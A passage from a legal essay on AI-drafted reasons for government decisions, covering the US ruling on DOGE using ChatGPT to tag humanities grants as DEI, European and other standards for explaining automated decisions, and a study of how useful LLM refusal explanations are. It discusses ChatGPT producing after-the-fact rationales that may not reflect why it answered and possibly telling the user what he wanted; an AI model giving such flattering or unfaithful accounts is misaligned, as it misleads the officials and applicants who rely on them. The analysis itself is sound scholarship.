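Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and later admitted he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or looked at the projects' websites.

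ChatGPT answered "Yes" for projects with little in common.

| Project | Explanation that followed "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | It would give insight into "Jewish thought" |
| A film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in 1873 | The event affected Black civil rights |
| A history of how plastics companies changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials, "#DEI" |
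| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising old broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | It would promote DEI by "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |

ChatGPT also exceeded the character limit, since its reply about plastics ran to nearly 180 characters. But much of the fault in these answers lies in the prompt, which asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI without defining DEI. Almost any project about people relates to diversity in some way by that standard.

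Fox copied the explanations word for word into his lists of grants, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". He sent the final lists to McDonald without telling him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

### The letters

Recipients did not see the rationales. Fox sent them a standard letter, and DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. One version gave several grounds, including that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda.

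The claim about compliance had no basis, because DOGE hadn't checked whether any recipient had followed the grant terms. The claim about the President's agenda was closer to the truth, but it was too general for a recipient to dispute easily. Someone restoring a Dutch house might have had a good answer to the charge that the work promoted DEI, but nobody told her about that charge.

The rationales became public only because recipients and scholarly associations sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none showed that anyone had used AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more. The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath.

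### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon decided the case on three grounds. First, DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave NEH's chair power over its grants, and McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions while McDonald merely let it use his name. (The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says that McDonald cancelled the grants, an account McMahon rejected.) Second, the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials were penalising views they associated with DEI and recipients they associated with the Biden administration. Third, they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

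The plaintiffs argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, but the judge did not hold that they were. Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 had made it doubtful that a trial court could hear this kind of claim about cancelled grants, and winning it would have given the plaintiffs nothing more. When she said that the link between the officials' classifications and the government's stated aims was weak enough to be "arbitrary or irrational", she was applying a constitutional test, not the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* and CBS News report the same three grounds as the opinion.

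She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and permanently barred it from giving effect to them, but did not order it to pay the money. Other courts don't have to follow her decision, because it came from a trial court, and the government was entitled to appeal it.

The free speech ground depends on the reasons the officials acted on. Nobody has a right to a humanities grant, and the government can refuse one for many reasons. But the Supreme Court held in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) that there are some reasons for which the government may not deny even a benefit that nobody has a right to. The government could therefore lawfully cancel a scholar's grant because she misused the money, but not because of her opinions.

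The officials' reason counts against them even if it rests on a mistake. McMahon relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city demoted a police officer because his superiors thought he was backing a candidate for mayor. He was actually collecting a campaign sign for his mother. The Supreme Court held that he could sue, because what mattered was the city's reason for demoting him. By the same reasoning, an official who cancels the Boston Pops grant because he thinks it promotes DEI is penalising a viewpoint, even if his rationale is absurd and recordings of Sousa marches don't express a viewpoint.

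### Judging an agency by the reasons it gives

The Administrative Procedure Act claim would have raised more general questions about what counts as an adequate reason. The Supreme Court has answered most of them in three cases.

US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, even if its lawyers later think of better ones. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on what it took to be established court rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rules didn't support the decision, and refused to uphold it on any ground the Commission had not relied on. The Commission then reached the same result on the basis of its own experience and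 the statute, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The road safety agency dropped the rule because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court set this decision aside because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. Under the standard the Court applied, an agency has to examine the relevant data and "articulate" a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Pasquale took the word "articulate" to imply thought.

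*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the case closest to the question of whether a stated reason is the real one. The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before then, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that Ross had the discretion to include the question and that the evidence could support including it, but sent the decision back to him because his stated reason appeared contrived. It added that further, unstated reasons do not by themselves invalidate a stated one.

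McMahon used the rules from these cases to explain why the government's 27 documents were not enough. She cited *State Farm* and *Department of Commerce* by name and stated the *Chenery* rule without naming the case. When the government quoted Justice Rehnquist's separate opinion in *State Farm*, where he wrote that a new administration may reassess its programmes, she pointed out his condition that the agency stay within the limits set by Congress. But she did not use any of the three rules to decide whether the cancellations were lawful, so applying them to ChatGPT's rationales is a comparison and not part of her ruling.

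On that comparison, *Chenery* would pose the least difficulty for the rationales. ChatGPT gave each explanation after answering "Yes", but Fox had them all in his spreadsheets before he sent the letters. So they may have been post hoc relative to ChatGPT's answers but not to the government's decision. The government would still have to explain why the letters relied on other grounds.

Many of the rationales would fail under *State Farm*, because a Dutch colonial house has no rational connection to the aims of the President's orders and because nobody looked at the applications. But this may be the easiest test for an agency to pass with a language model's help. If Fox had defined DEI, uploaded the applications and asked for a page on each grant, he would have had much more plausible explanations, even if he had read none of them.

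Under *Department of Commerce*, a court would have to ask whether DEI was the real reason or a cover for cancelling whatever the previous administration had funded. The comparison is imperfect because Ross gave a respectable reason in place of the real one, while the officials here were fairly open about both aims. McDonald testified that they wanted a "clean slate", and DOGE announced online that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

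### Whether the rationales changed the outcome

McMahon found that officials had identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and cancelled them on "that basis alone". Her other figures make this doubtful. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington. If the 1,057 are among the 1,477, about 420 of the cancelled grants had no DEI label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep, so the 40 survivors presumably had no label either. DOGE therefore cancelled every labelled grant and about 91% of the unlabelled ones (420 out of 460).

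This comparison of different grants is not a counterfactual test, but it suggests that most of the labelled grants would have lost their funding anyway. McMahon says elsewhere that officials flagged the grants uniformly because they were Biden grants. Either ground may have been enough to cancel them, just as either fact about Clark was enough for the scholarship model to refuse her. The judge did not have to choose between the grounds because the Constitution prohibited both.

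The label may have mattered more when Fox first ran his prompt. Wolfson testified that the review was originally about DEI and that Fox and Cavanaugh later widened it to grants that didn't fit the administration's priorities. In March, a "Yes" from ChatGPT could have moved a grant that staff had rated not applicable onto the cancellation list, but by April the same grant might have been on the list regardless of the answer.

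There is less reason to think that the explanations after the "Yes" had any effect. McDonald's email came close to testing this. He objected to cancelling grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI. If the officials had been relying on those explanations, his objection should have saved some grants or at least led someone to review them, but Fox and Cavanaugh dismissed it. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a case where he had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant.

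The explanations were useful because they made a list of cancellations look like the result of 1,000 separate assessments. McDonald had one in front of him for each grant but didn't know where they came from. When the plaintiffs' lawyers later showed him some of them, he agreed that they made no sense or misdescribed the project.

### An answer before its explanation

Fox's instructions also required ChatGPT to write "Yes" or "No" before its explanation, so the sentence about cultural heritage played no part in producing the "Yes" for the Boston Pops. ChatGPT wrote that sentence to follow the "Yes", and the description of old concert recordings contained little it could use to explain that answer.

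The explanation for the Colfax film may still be accurate, because the description mentioned violence against Black Americans, and that probably made "Yes" more likely. Some versions of ChatGPT generate reasoning before they reply, and McMahon doesn't say which version Fox used. If Fox put many descriptions into one conversation, the explanation for one grant could also have influenced the answer for the next.

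Two projects about veterans show how little ChatGPT's explanations can reveal about its decisions. It answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American soldiers' experiences, saying the project would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, saying it "focuses on veterans". Both projects focused on veterans, so that can't explain the different answers. McMahon concludes that ethnicity does. She is probably right, but the projects differed in other ways too. Someone could test her conclusion by replacing "Chinese American" with "West Texan" in the first description and running the prompt many times.

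Another simple test would be to make ChatGPT start its reply with "No". If it then explained just as fluently why the Colfax film had nothing to do with DEI, the original explanation would be weak evidence of why it had answered "Yes".

McMahon treats the rationales in two ways that are hard to reconcile. She says it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to satisfy him, though she does not find that it did. But she also says that in hundreds of cases the rationale makes clear that ChatGPT classified a grant "solely because" it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. A rationale made up to satisfy a user would be poor evidence of that, and the experiments on stated reasons give further grounds for not taking such explanations at face value. This problem does not undermine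 her ruling, because she had better evidence about the officials. Fox's own search terms named protected groups, and he testified that the Colfax film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

### Whose reason it was

Fox asked ChatGPT whether each project related to DEI, not whether to cancel it. Many of its explanations read like praise. ChatGPT wrote, for instance, that the discussions of Chinese American soldiers would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. That is a reason to cancel the grant only if a connection with DEI counts against a project, and that premise came from the officials and the President's orders. Similarly, SmartCredit's label was a reason to refuse a loan only because the bank had a rule against high-risk lending. So even someone who believes that ChatGPT has reasons should credit it only with a reason for answering "Yes".

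The officials' premise also conflicted with the statute they were supposed to apply. Congress told NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. The officials therefore counted against many of these projects something ChatGPT had noticed that the law treated as a point in their favour. A rationale could be true, specific and an accurate account of ChatGPT's answer without justifying a cancellation.

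The government nevertheless argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that lawyers who file AI-invented citations could also blame the AI, but most of them accept their punishment. She held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether a rationale made sense. She concluded that once the government uses an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own "for constitutional purposes".

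A Nevada referee, by contrast, would make a drafted reason her own by checking it and agreeing with it. In the case of the Boston Pops, Fox presumably acted because ChatGPT had answered "Yes", and there is no sign that he had any view about recordings and cultural heritage. He may have shared the reason given for the Colfax film, but he endorsed it only later, under questioning. The court held the government responsible for both rationales without having to distinguish between them. That rule is sensible, because otherwise officials could reduce their responsibility by reading less of what their software wrote.

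Legal attribution can also vary with its purpose. The US government generally cannot be sued without its consent, but courts can stop officials who exceed their powers by treating them as not acting for the government. McMahon relied on that principle to hear the case, and then held that the same officials' actions were the government's own under the Constitution. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns whether a court may intervene and the second concerns who must answer for the harm. Neither depends on what, if anything, DOGE staff or ChatGPT took to count against a grant.

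She also did not decide whether a language model can have reasons. She held the government responsible for Fox's keyword searches on much the same basis, and nobody thinks a keyword search has reasons. She would presumably have said the same if Fox had paid a student, who certainly can have reasons, to write the rationales. Her conclusion does not depend on her remarks that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and that many rationales showed an "utter lack of reasoning", which might seem to support opposite answers to the question.

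Holding the government responsible would achieve less if its software gave no explanations. If DOGE had used a classifier like SmartCredit to give each grant an unexplained score, and projects about Black history had received worse scores, the government would still be responsible for those scores. But when a policy does not openly classify people by race, American law generally requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, and an unexplained score does not prove one. The plaintiffs would have had to find evidence of that purpose in the officials' emails and testimony, or test the classifier to show that it was responding to race.

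## A refused licence and the legal standards for giving reasons

In an imaginary case, Ms Tramp applies to her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses because a licence "would be contrary to the public interest". It gives no further reason and won't let her see the program. When she goes to court, officials come up with their own reasons. *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), in the Italian Journal of Public Law, analyses the refusal under Austrian and Chinese law, and other specialists did the same for nine more legal systems.

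Most of them think that one sentence about the public interest is not enough. Wang cites a 2021 case in which a Chinese city refused a licence to sell liquefied petroleum gas. Officials stressed that the gas is flammable, explosive and toxic, but the court found no evidence that the applicant failed any legal condition. The gas is equally dangerous whoever sells it, so the danger couldn't explain why the city refused this applicant.

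A language model could easily have given Ms Tramp a more specific explanation, for example that the pavement is too narrow for a queue and that two other kiosks already serve the street. Some legal standards require little more than that such an explanation be clear, relevant and supported by the file. Others require it to match how the authority decided, or to help Ms Tramp work out what to do next.

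### Discretion reserved for officials

German law restricts fully automated decisions regardless of the reasons given for them. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a *margin of judgement*. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to grant a licence that it "may" grant. It has a margin of judgement when courts leave it to assess whether a condition is met, and grading an exam answer is a standard example.

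Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer conclude that under German law the refusal of Ms Tramp's licence is unlawful, because the program weighed factors against one another, a task the law reserves for people. The authority can't repair this error afterwards. But the error alone wouldn't get Ms Tramp her licence. She has to show that the law entitles her to one, and the court will uphold the refusal if the authority produces compelling legal grounds against her.

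Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat the refusal as fully automated. Parona, who wrote the EU answer, reads the same facts as a human decision that relied heavily on the program. The difference could be decisive because section 35a restricts only decisions made entirely by automatic means. If an official reads the program's opinion and signs, the section may not apply, even if she spends no more time on the refusal than Nevada planned to give its referees.

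The law reserves discretion for people because legislators grant it when they can't foresee every case and want somebody to consider the one at hand. Software that applies instructions written last year, or patterns from past files, may miss whatever is new about Ms Tramp's kiosk. German law does not apply this idea uniformly. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, traces fully automated decisions to a 2016 law on modernising taxation. Tax and social security law permits full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. Most German states have since copied the stricter wording of section 35a.

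One objection is that officials often exercise discretion by routine. Someone who handles forty kiosk applications a month doesn't think afresh about the public interest each time. German courts have a doctrine for this called *intended discretion*. *Ermessen der Verwaltung* (Mohr Siebeck, 2025) explains that the courts hold that some provisions which look open in fact prescribe a normal outcome, and that an authority may depart from it only in exceptional cases. In a normal case the result of the weighing is already fixed, and the authority doesn't have to explain how it used its discretion. It is hard to see what the applicant gains if a person, rather than a program, applies such an answer.

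She benefits only if the person would notice that her case is exceptional. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications have some unusual feature and a program flags 45 of them. The other five applicants get the standard answer, in letters that look just like those sent to the 950 ordinary applicants. Nyman-Metcalf reports Estonian rulings from December 2022 on similar software, which checked whether forestry notifications met the rules and referred problem cases to an official. The court accepted the arrangement because the software couldn't exercise discretion, but said that complainants could have won by showing that it had failed to refer a case it should have.

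The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer the German tax rule to section 35a for routine decisions, provided that the authority tests how well its software recognises exceptions. Language models may recognise them better than older programs because they can pick up a fact that nobody thought to list, such as Ahmed's year of caring, but someone still has to decide how much that fact should count.

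In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini argues that authorities increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design an automated system. She wants to replace the division between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions with one between human, automated and hybrid decisions. That would make it clearer who or what decided Ms Tramp's case. But Ms Tramp would also need to know whether the rules left the authority a choice, because that determines whether citing a rule is enough to explain the refusal.

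### The considerations that moved the authority

Section 39 of the same German Act governs what reasons must contain. Bavaria's counterpart, in Gesetze Bayern's *BayVwVfG*, requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds that *moved* it to its decision. For a discretionary decision, the reasons should also show the considerations the authority proceeded from. This comes close to requiring operative reasons.

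The duty to give reasons has exceptions. An authority doesn't have to give reasons when it grants an application without affecting anyone else's rights, or when the recipient already knows its view of the matter. The federal section also exempts decisions made with automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances of the case don't call for reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think none of these exceptions applies to Ms Tramp.

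They then ask what section 39 would require if Germany allowed full automation of discretionary decisions. Handing over the source code would probably not be enough, because neither Ms Tramp nor the judges could learn from it why she was refused the licence. An official's own view of why someone might refuse her would not be enough either, because German law lets an authority add missing reasons later only if it actually relied on them at the time. The authority would therefore have to investigate why the program gave a negative opinion. If the program were too opaque for that, the court would order a new decision and prohibit the authority from using the program to make it.

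A language model could write a paragraph in the form that section 39 requires. To rely on that paragraph, the authority would have to show, for example with a counterfactual test, that the pavement and the other kiosks affected the result. The test would identify only causes, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer seem to require only the "determining factors" behind the program's decision, which is a weaker requirement than the one for officials.

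Courts could still find many errors under the weaker requirement. German courts overturn discretionary decisions when an authority relies on a forbidden factor, ignores a relevant one or gives a factor the wrong weight. Tests on the file can reveal all three errors. Courts also overturn a decision when the authority didn't exercise its discretion at all. A list of factors can't show whether it did, because the dispute is about whether any official considered the case, much as it was in *Pintarich*.

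Legal systems differ more over reasons given after a decision. According to Anthony, the orthodox English view is that reasons must come from the decision-maker and date from the time of the decision. Later evidence may clarify those reasons but not replace them. He thinks a court might be more flexible if a private company's trade secrets made it hard to examine the program directly. In the EU answer, Parona expects judges to reject reasons first given during a court case, because people need them to decide whether to sue. Chinese courts exclude evidence that an authority gathers after its decision, and American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted.

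Dutch judges have more options. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that a court can let the authority repair its reasons while the case is pending, then annul the refusal but leave its effects in place. Ms Tramp would then win her case but still have no licence. An Austrian court would instead decide her application itself and give its own reasons.

Language models make these rules about timing more important, because an authority can now produce a dozen plausible reasons during a trial with almost no effort. They also make the rules easier to get round. If a model writes the reasons before the authority sends the letter, the reasons are on time even if no official read them and they had no effect on the result.

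### Access to the program

The leading Italian rulings were about software that assigned teachers to schools. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm used in this way contains an administrative rule, which citizens and judges must be able to know and review. It said that people had to exercise any discretion when they designed the software and could not leave it to the software itself. In December 2019, however, the court saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to non-discretionary decisions, as German law does.

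D'Ancona, who wrote the Italian answer, explains that an authority must disclose the priorities it built into the procedure and the data it selected as relevant. A supplier can't keep its software confidential once an authority uses it to exercise public power. In 2017 a court in Lazio found a description of the algorithm insufficient and required the source code. Ms Tramp would therefore get the code. The authority could also send her a later note explaining the decision, but a court might still annul the refusal, especially if the note gave different reasons from those that led to the refusal.

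These rulings suit software that follows written rules, such as "fill posts in order of rank", because someone who can read the code can find the rule. A language model's files contain billions of numbers, and no single number represents the priority it gives to narrow pavements. The authority's instructions to the model would usually be much more informative. If an official had written "protect existing kiosks from competition", Ms Tramp could argue that this is irrelevant to the purpose of the licensing law. In the humanities grants case, too, Fox's prompt revealed more than anything in ChatGPT's internal calculations could have.

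French law is more specific about what an applicant can request. According to Lanna, the authority must say how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used, what operations it performed, and which parameters applied to the applicant, with their weights where applicable. France's Constitutional Council has added that the authority must control the system and its development well enough to explain in detail how the system treated the person. An authority that rents a language model from a company would find this standard difficult to meet. It could estimate a fact's weight with a counterfactual test, but it can't read the weight directly from the model, and the company may replace the model the following month.

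Spanish courts disagreed over whether to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. Cerrillo-i-Martínez describes a 2024 ruling that kept the code secret, partly for security and partly because a government decision is lawful if it conforms to the law, whatever software produced it. Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Supreme Court overruled this in September 2025 and ordered access. The earlier court's argument about lawfulness has some force for BOSCO, since anyone who knows a household's circumstances can check them against the published conditions. It has much less force in Ms Tramp's case, because if the rules permit both a licence and a refusal, comparing the result with the rules can't show that the authority chose on proper grounds.

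European data protection law gives her another route. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars argued for years over whether this means a full explanation, and Williams discusses the debate in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*. The Court of Justice clarified the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A general account of how credit checks work would not be enough, nor would a complex formula, because she has to be able to understand the explanation. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

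That suggestion amounts to reporting a counterfactual test. An authority that uses a language model should run the test itself rather than ask the model, because Mayne and colleagues found that models were bad at saying what would have changed their own predictions. The authority might argue that the right doesn't apply to Ms Tramp's case, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing and an official decided her case. That argument might fail, because in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a score as an automated decision where the organisation receiving it draws strongly on it.

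Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An official could explain the system's role without the model's help. A model could draft an account of the main elements, but an official would have to check that they were the elements of this decision.

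It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, which the preamble on EUR-Lex confirms. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the delayed sections, so an authority could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply. Ms Tramp may not benefit either way, since Parona doubts that software for kiosk licences counts as high-risk.

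### Reasons judged as a text

Canadian and English courts usually begin with what the decision-maker wrote. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian agents. The Supreme Court of Canada said that a reasonable decision shows justification, transparency and intelligibility. Judges must read the reasons together with the record and ask whether they form a coherent chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. It isn't enough that someone *could* justify the result, and judges may not supply better reasons of their own. The reasons must also respond to the person's main arguments, and be fuller when the decision could have severe consequences for that person.

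English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and sometimes fairness requires them. The usual test of whether reasons are adequate comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), which concerned a woman who wanted to keep living in a mobile home on protected land. Reasons must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as they did and what they concluded on the main disputed issues. They should also let a disappointed applicant assess the chances of getting some alternative permission. They can be short and need not mention every consideration. A court will intervene only if inadequate reasons have substantially harmed the person challenging them.

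A language model could often meet the textual part of both tests. Pasquale accepts that generative AI may reliably produce reasons for decisions. If Ms Tramp had argued that commuters need maps and that the pavement is wide enough, a model could address both points more thoroughly than an overworked official. She would benefit from this even if nobody had acted on the reasons, because she could check them. If the letter said that two kiosks already served the street and there was only one, she would have strong grounds to challenge the refusal. She could also point out that the authority had licensed a kiosk on a narrower pavement last year.

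The weakness appears when both outcomes are lawful. The model could defend granting the licence as well as refusing it, just as it could defend an award to Ahmed or to Brown, and a court would see only the refusal. *Vavilov* offers some protection because it requires the decision-maker to justify the decision through her own reasons. A judge who learned that she had never read the letter might conclude that she hadn't done so, but the letter is unlikely to reveal this.

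The EU's duty to give reasons has a similar gap. It binds mainly the EU's own institutions, so Parona has to imagine a European body in place of the local authority. The reasons don't have to cover every detail, but they must be clear enough for the person affected to see whether the decision might be unlawful, and for a court to review it. Parona thinks referring to an unintelligible negative opinion would fail even this modest standard, but a readable paragraph from a language model might pass.

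Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) examines whether this duty can work when EU bodies rely on AI systems. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since narrowed one of those gaps for automated decisions about personal data. Lancos, in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, still describes the safeguards in data protection law and the AI Act as fragmented and incomplete.

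The standards fall into rough groups, though several look at more than one thing.

| Standard | What the explanation must do | What a court mainly examines | Could a language model supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 39, Germany | State the considerations that moved the authority | Process | Only if the authority verifies its account |
| Italian rulings | Make the algorithm's criteria, priorities and data knowable | Process | Doubtful; the authority's instructions would help more |
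| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Process, and whether the person can understand and use the explanation | Only with tests on the person's own data |
| Article 86, AI Act | Explain the system's role and the decision's main elements | Process and text | Partly; an official must describe the system's role |
| *Vavilov*, Canada | Give a coherent and responsive justification | Text, read with the record | Usually, if the decision-maker adopts it |
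| *Porter*, England | Explain conclusions on the main issues and let the applicant assess her prospects | Text and use | The text, usually; the prospects, less reliably |
| EU duty to give reasons | Let the person decide whether to sue and let a court review | Text and use | Often |

### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) measured how often a language model's explanation would help someone who acted on it. The study used seven systems of fixed rules. Four controlled access to computing resources, and three came from US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. The rules determined each decision, and 20 models then produced a total of 141,750 explanations. In most conditions, the models had the text of the rules.

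In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a home they could live in. Either fact was enough to disqualify them. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained that their assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. The explanation was true, but if the family had spent some of their savings and applied again, they would still have been ineligible because of the home.

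Arunkumar V counts an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. Suppose that *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the smallest sets of changeable facts that are each enough for a refusal, and that *C* is the set of changeable facts cited in the explanation. The explanation is useful exactly when

*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

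In words, it must cite at least one fact from every sufficient reason. The family's reasons were {assets} and {home}, so citing only assets left out the second reason. If all the reasons share a fact, citing that fact is enough. This was the case in a system based on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where every reason for a refusal included the person's role. In the other six systems, at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that was enough to cite alone.

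The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave useful explanations for 92 to 99% of these refusals, while small open models did so for 23 to 70%. When a refusal had four or more separate reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

Whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted its usefulness no better than a coin toss. Three language models graded the explanations for correctness and gave 84 to 89% of them one of the top two marks out of five. But when Arunkumar V asked GPT-6 Luna whether acting on an explanation would work, it rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time. An authority that checks its letters only for accuracy would therefore miss most of the useless explanations, which it could find by asking whether acting on them would work.

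All 14 open models that had started below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points, when asked to name every rule behind a refusal. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference to the three small models that Arunkumar V tested this way. More than 80% of their explanations then proposed a usable change, but only 17 to 21% proposed changes that would have reversed the decision. The same problem could arise with the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. This information helps her only if the authority has checked the new result against every rule.

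The cases were artificial combinations of facts under simplified rules, so these percentages don't measure how often real applicants receive bad advice. The main measure is also lenient, because it counts an explanation as useful if some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even if the model suggested a different change. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons would have stood despite any change an applicant could reasonably make. A useful letter would tell these applicants not to bother reapplying, but the study did not measure whether models do this.

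### When no change guarantees a licence

Arunkumar V could check the explanations because the rules gave one answer for every combination of facts. The rules for Ms Tramp's licence leave the authority a choice. Suppose the authority says it refused her because the pavement was too narrow, and she finds a wider one. It may still refuse her, perhaps because of the other kiosks nearby. It could also have granted her a licence at the original site. Since the facts did not force the authority to refuse her, no change in them is certain to reverse the decision.

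Listing every reason also helps less. An official might have five considerations against the kiosk without knowing which led to the refusal. If Ms Tramp deals with all five, she may spend far more than she needs to. She might do better to strengthen something in her favour, for example by showing that nobody else near the station sells maps, but she would not learn this from a list of objections.

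If a language model recommends the decision, the authority can estimate her chances by running the model repeatedly. Suppose it recommends refusal in 900 of 1,000 runs for the old site and in 350 of 1,000 for the new one. The authority could then tell her that moving would probably help, which would be more honest than promising success. But this is only a forecast of what the software will do. If the authority changes the model or its instructions before she reapplies, the forecast may be useless, even though nothing about her kiosk or the law has changed.

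An official can offer something firmer, because she can commit the authority. German law allows an authority to assure someone in writing that it will make a particular decision later, and the assurance is binding unless the facts or the law change in a way that matters. A refusal letter saying that the only serious objection was the pavement would not usually amount to such an assurance. It would still give Ms Tramp an argument if the authority later objected to something else, because, as Schauer argues, giving a reason is like making a promise. Only someone with authority over the licence can commit to what the assurance or the letter says, even if a model drafted it.

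The standard in *Porter* is realistic for discretionary decisions because it requires reasons that let an applicant assess her prospects, not reasons that let her be sure of success. Ms Tramp could assess hers if the council told her which objections it would consider serious even on their own, and which of them she could address. If the council wants to keep the square empty, it should say so, because a wider pavement there would not help her.

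Her next application would also test the reason given for the first refusal. If she moves to a wider pavement in the same street, changes nothing else, and the authority now refuses her because of the other kiosks, it will have to explain why it didn't mention them before. It may have had two sufficient grounds from the start, as the scholarship model may have had for refusing Clark, or the pavement may never have mattered. An official who expects to have to explain the omission has a good reason to mention the other kiosks in the first refusal letter.
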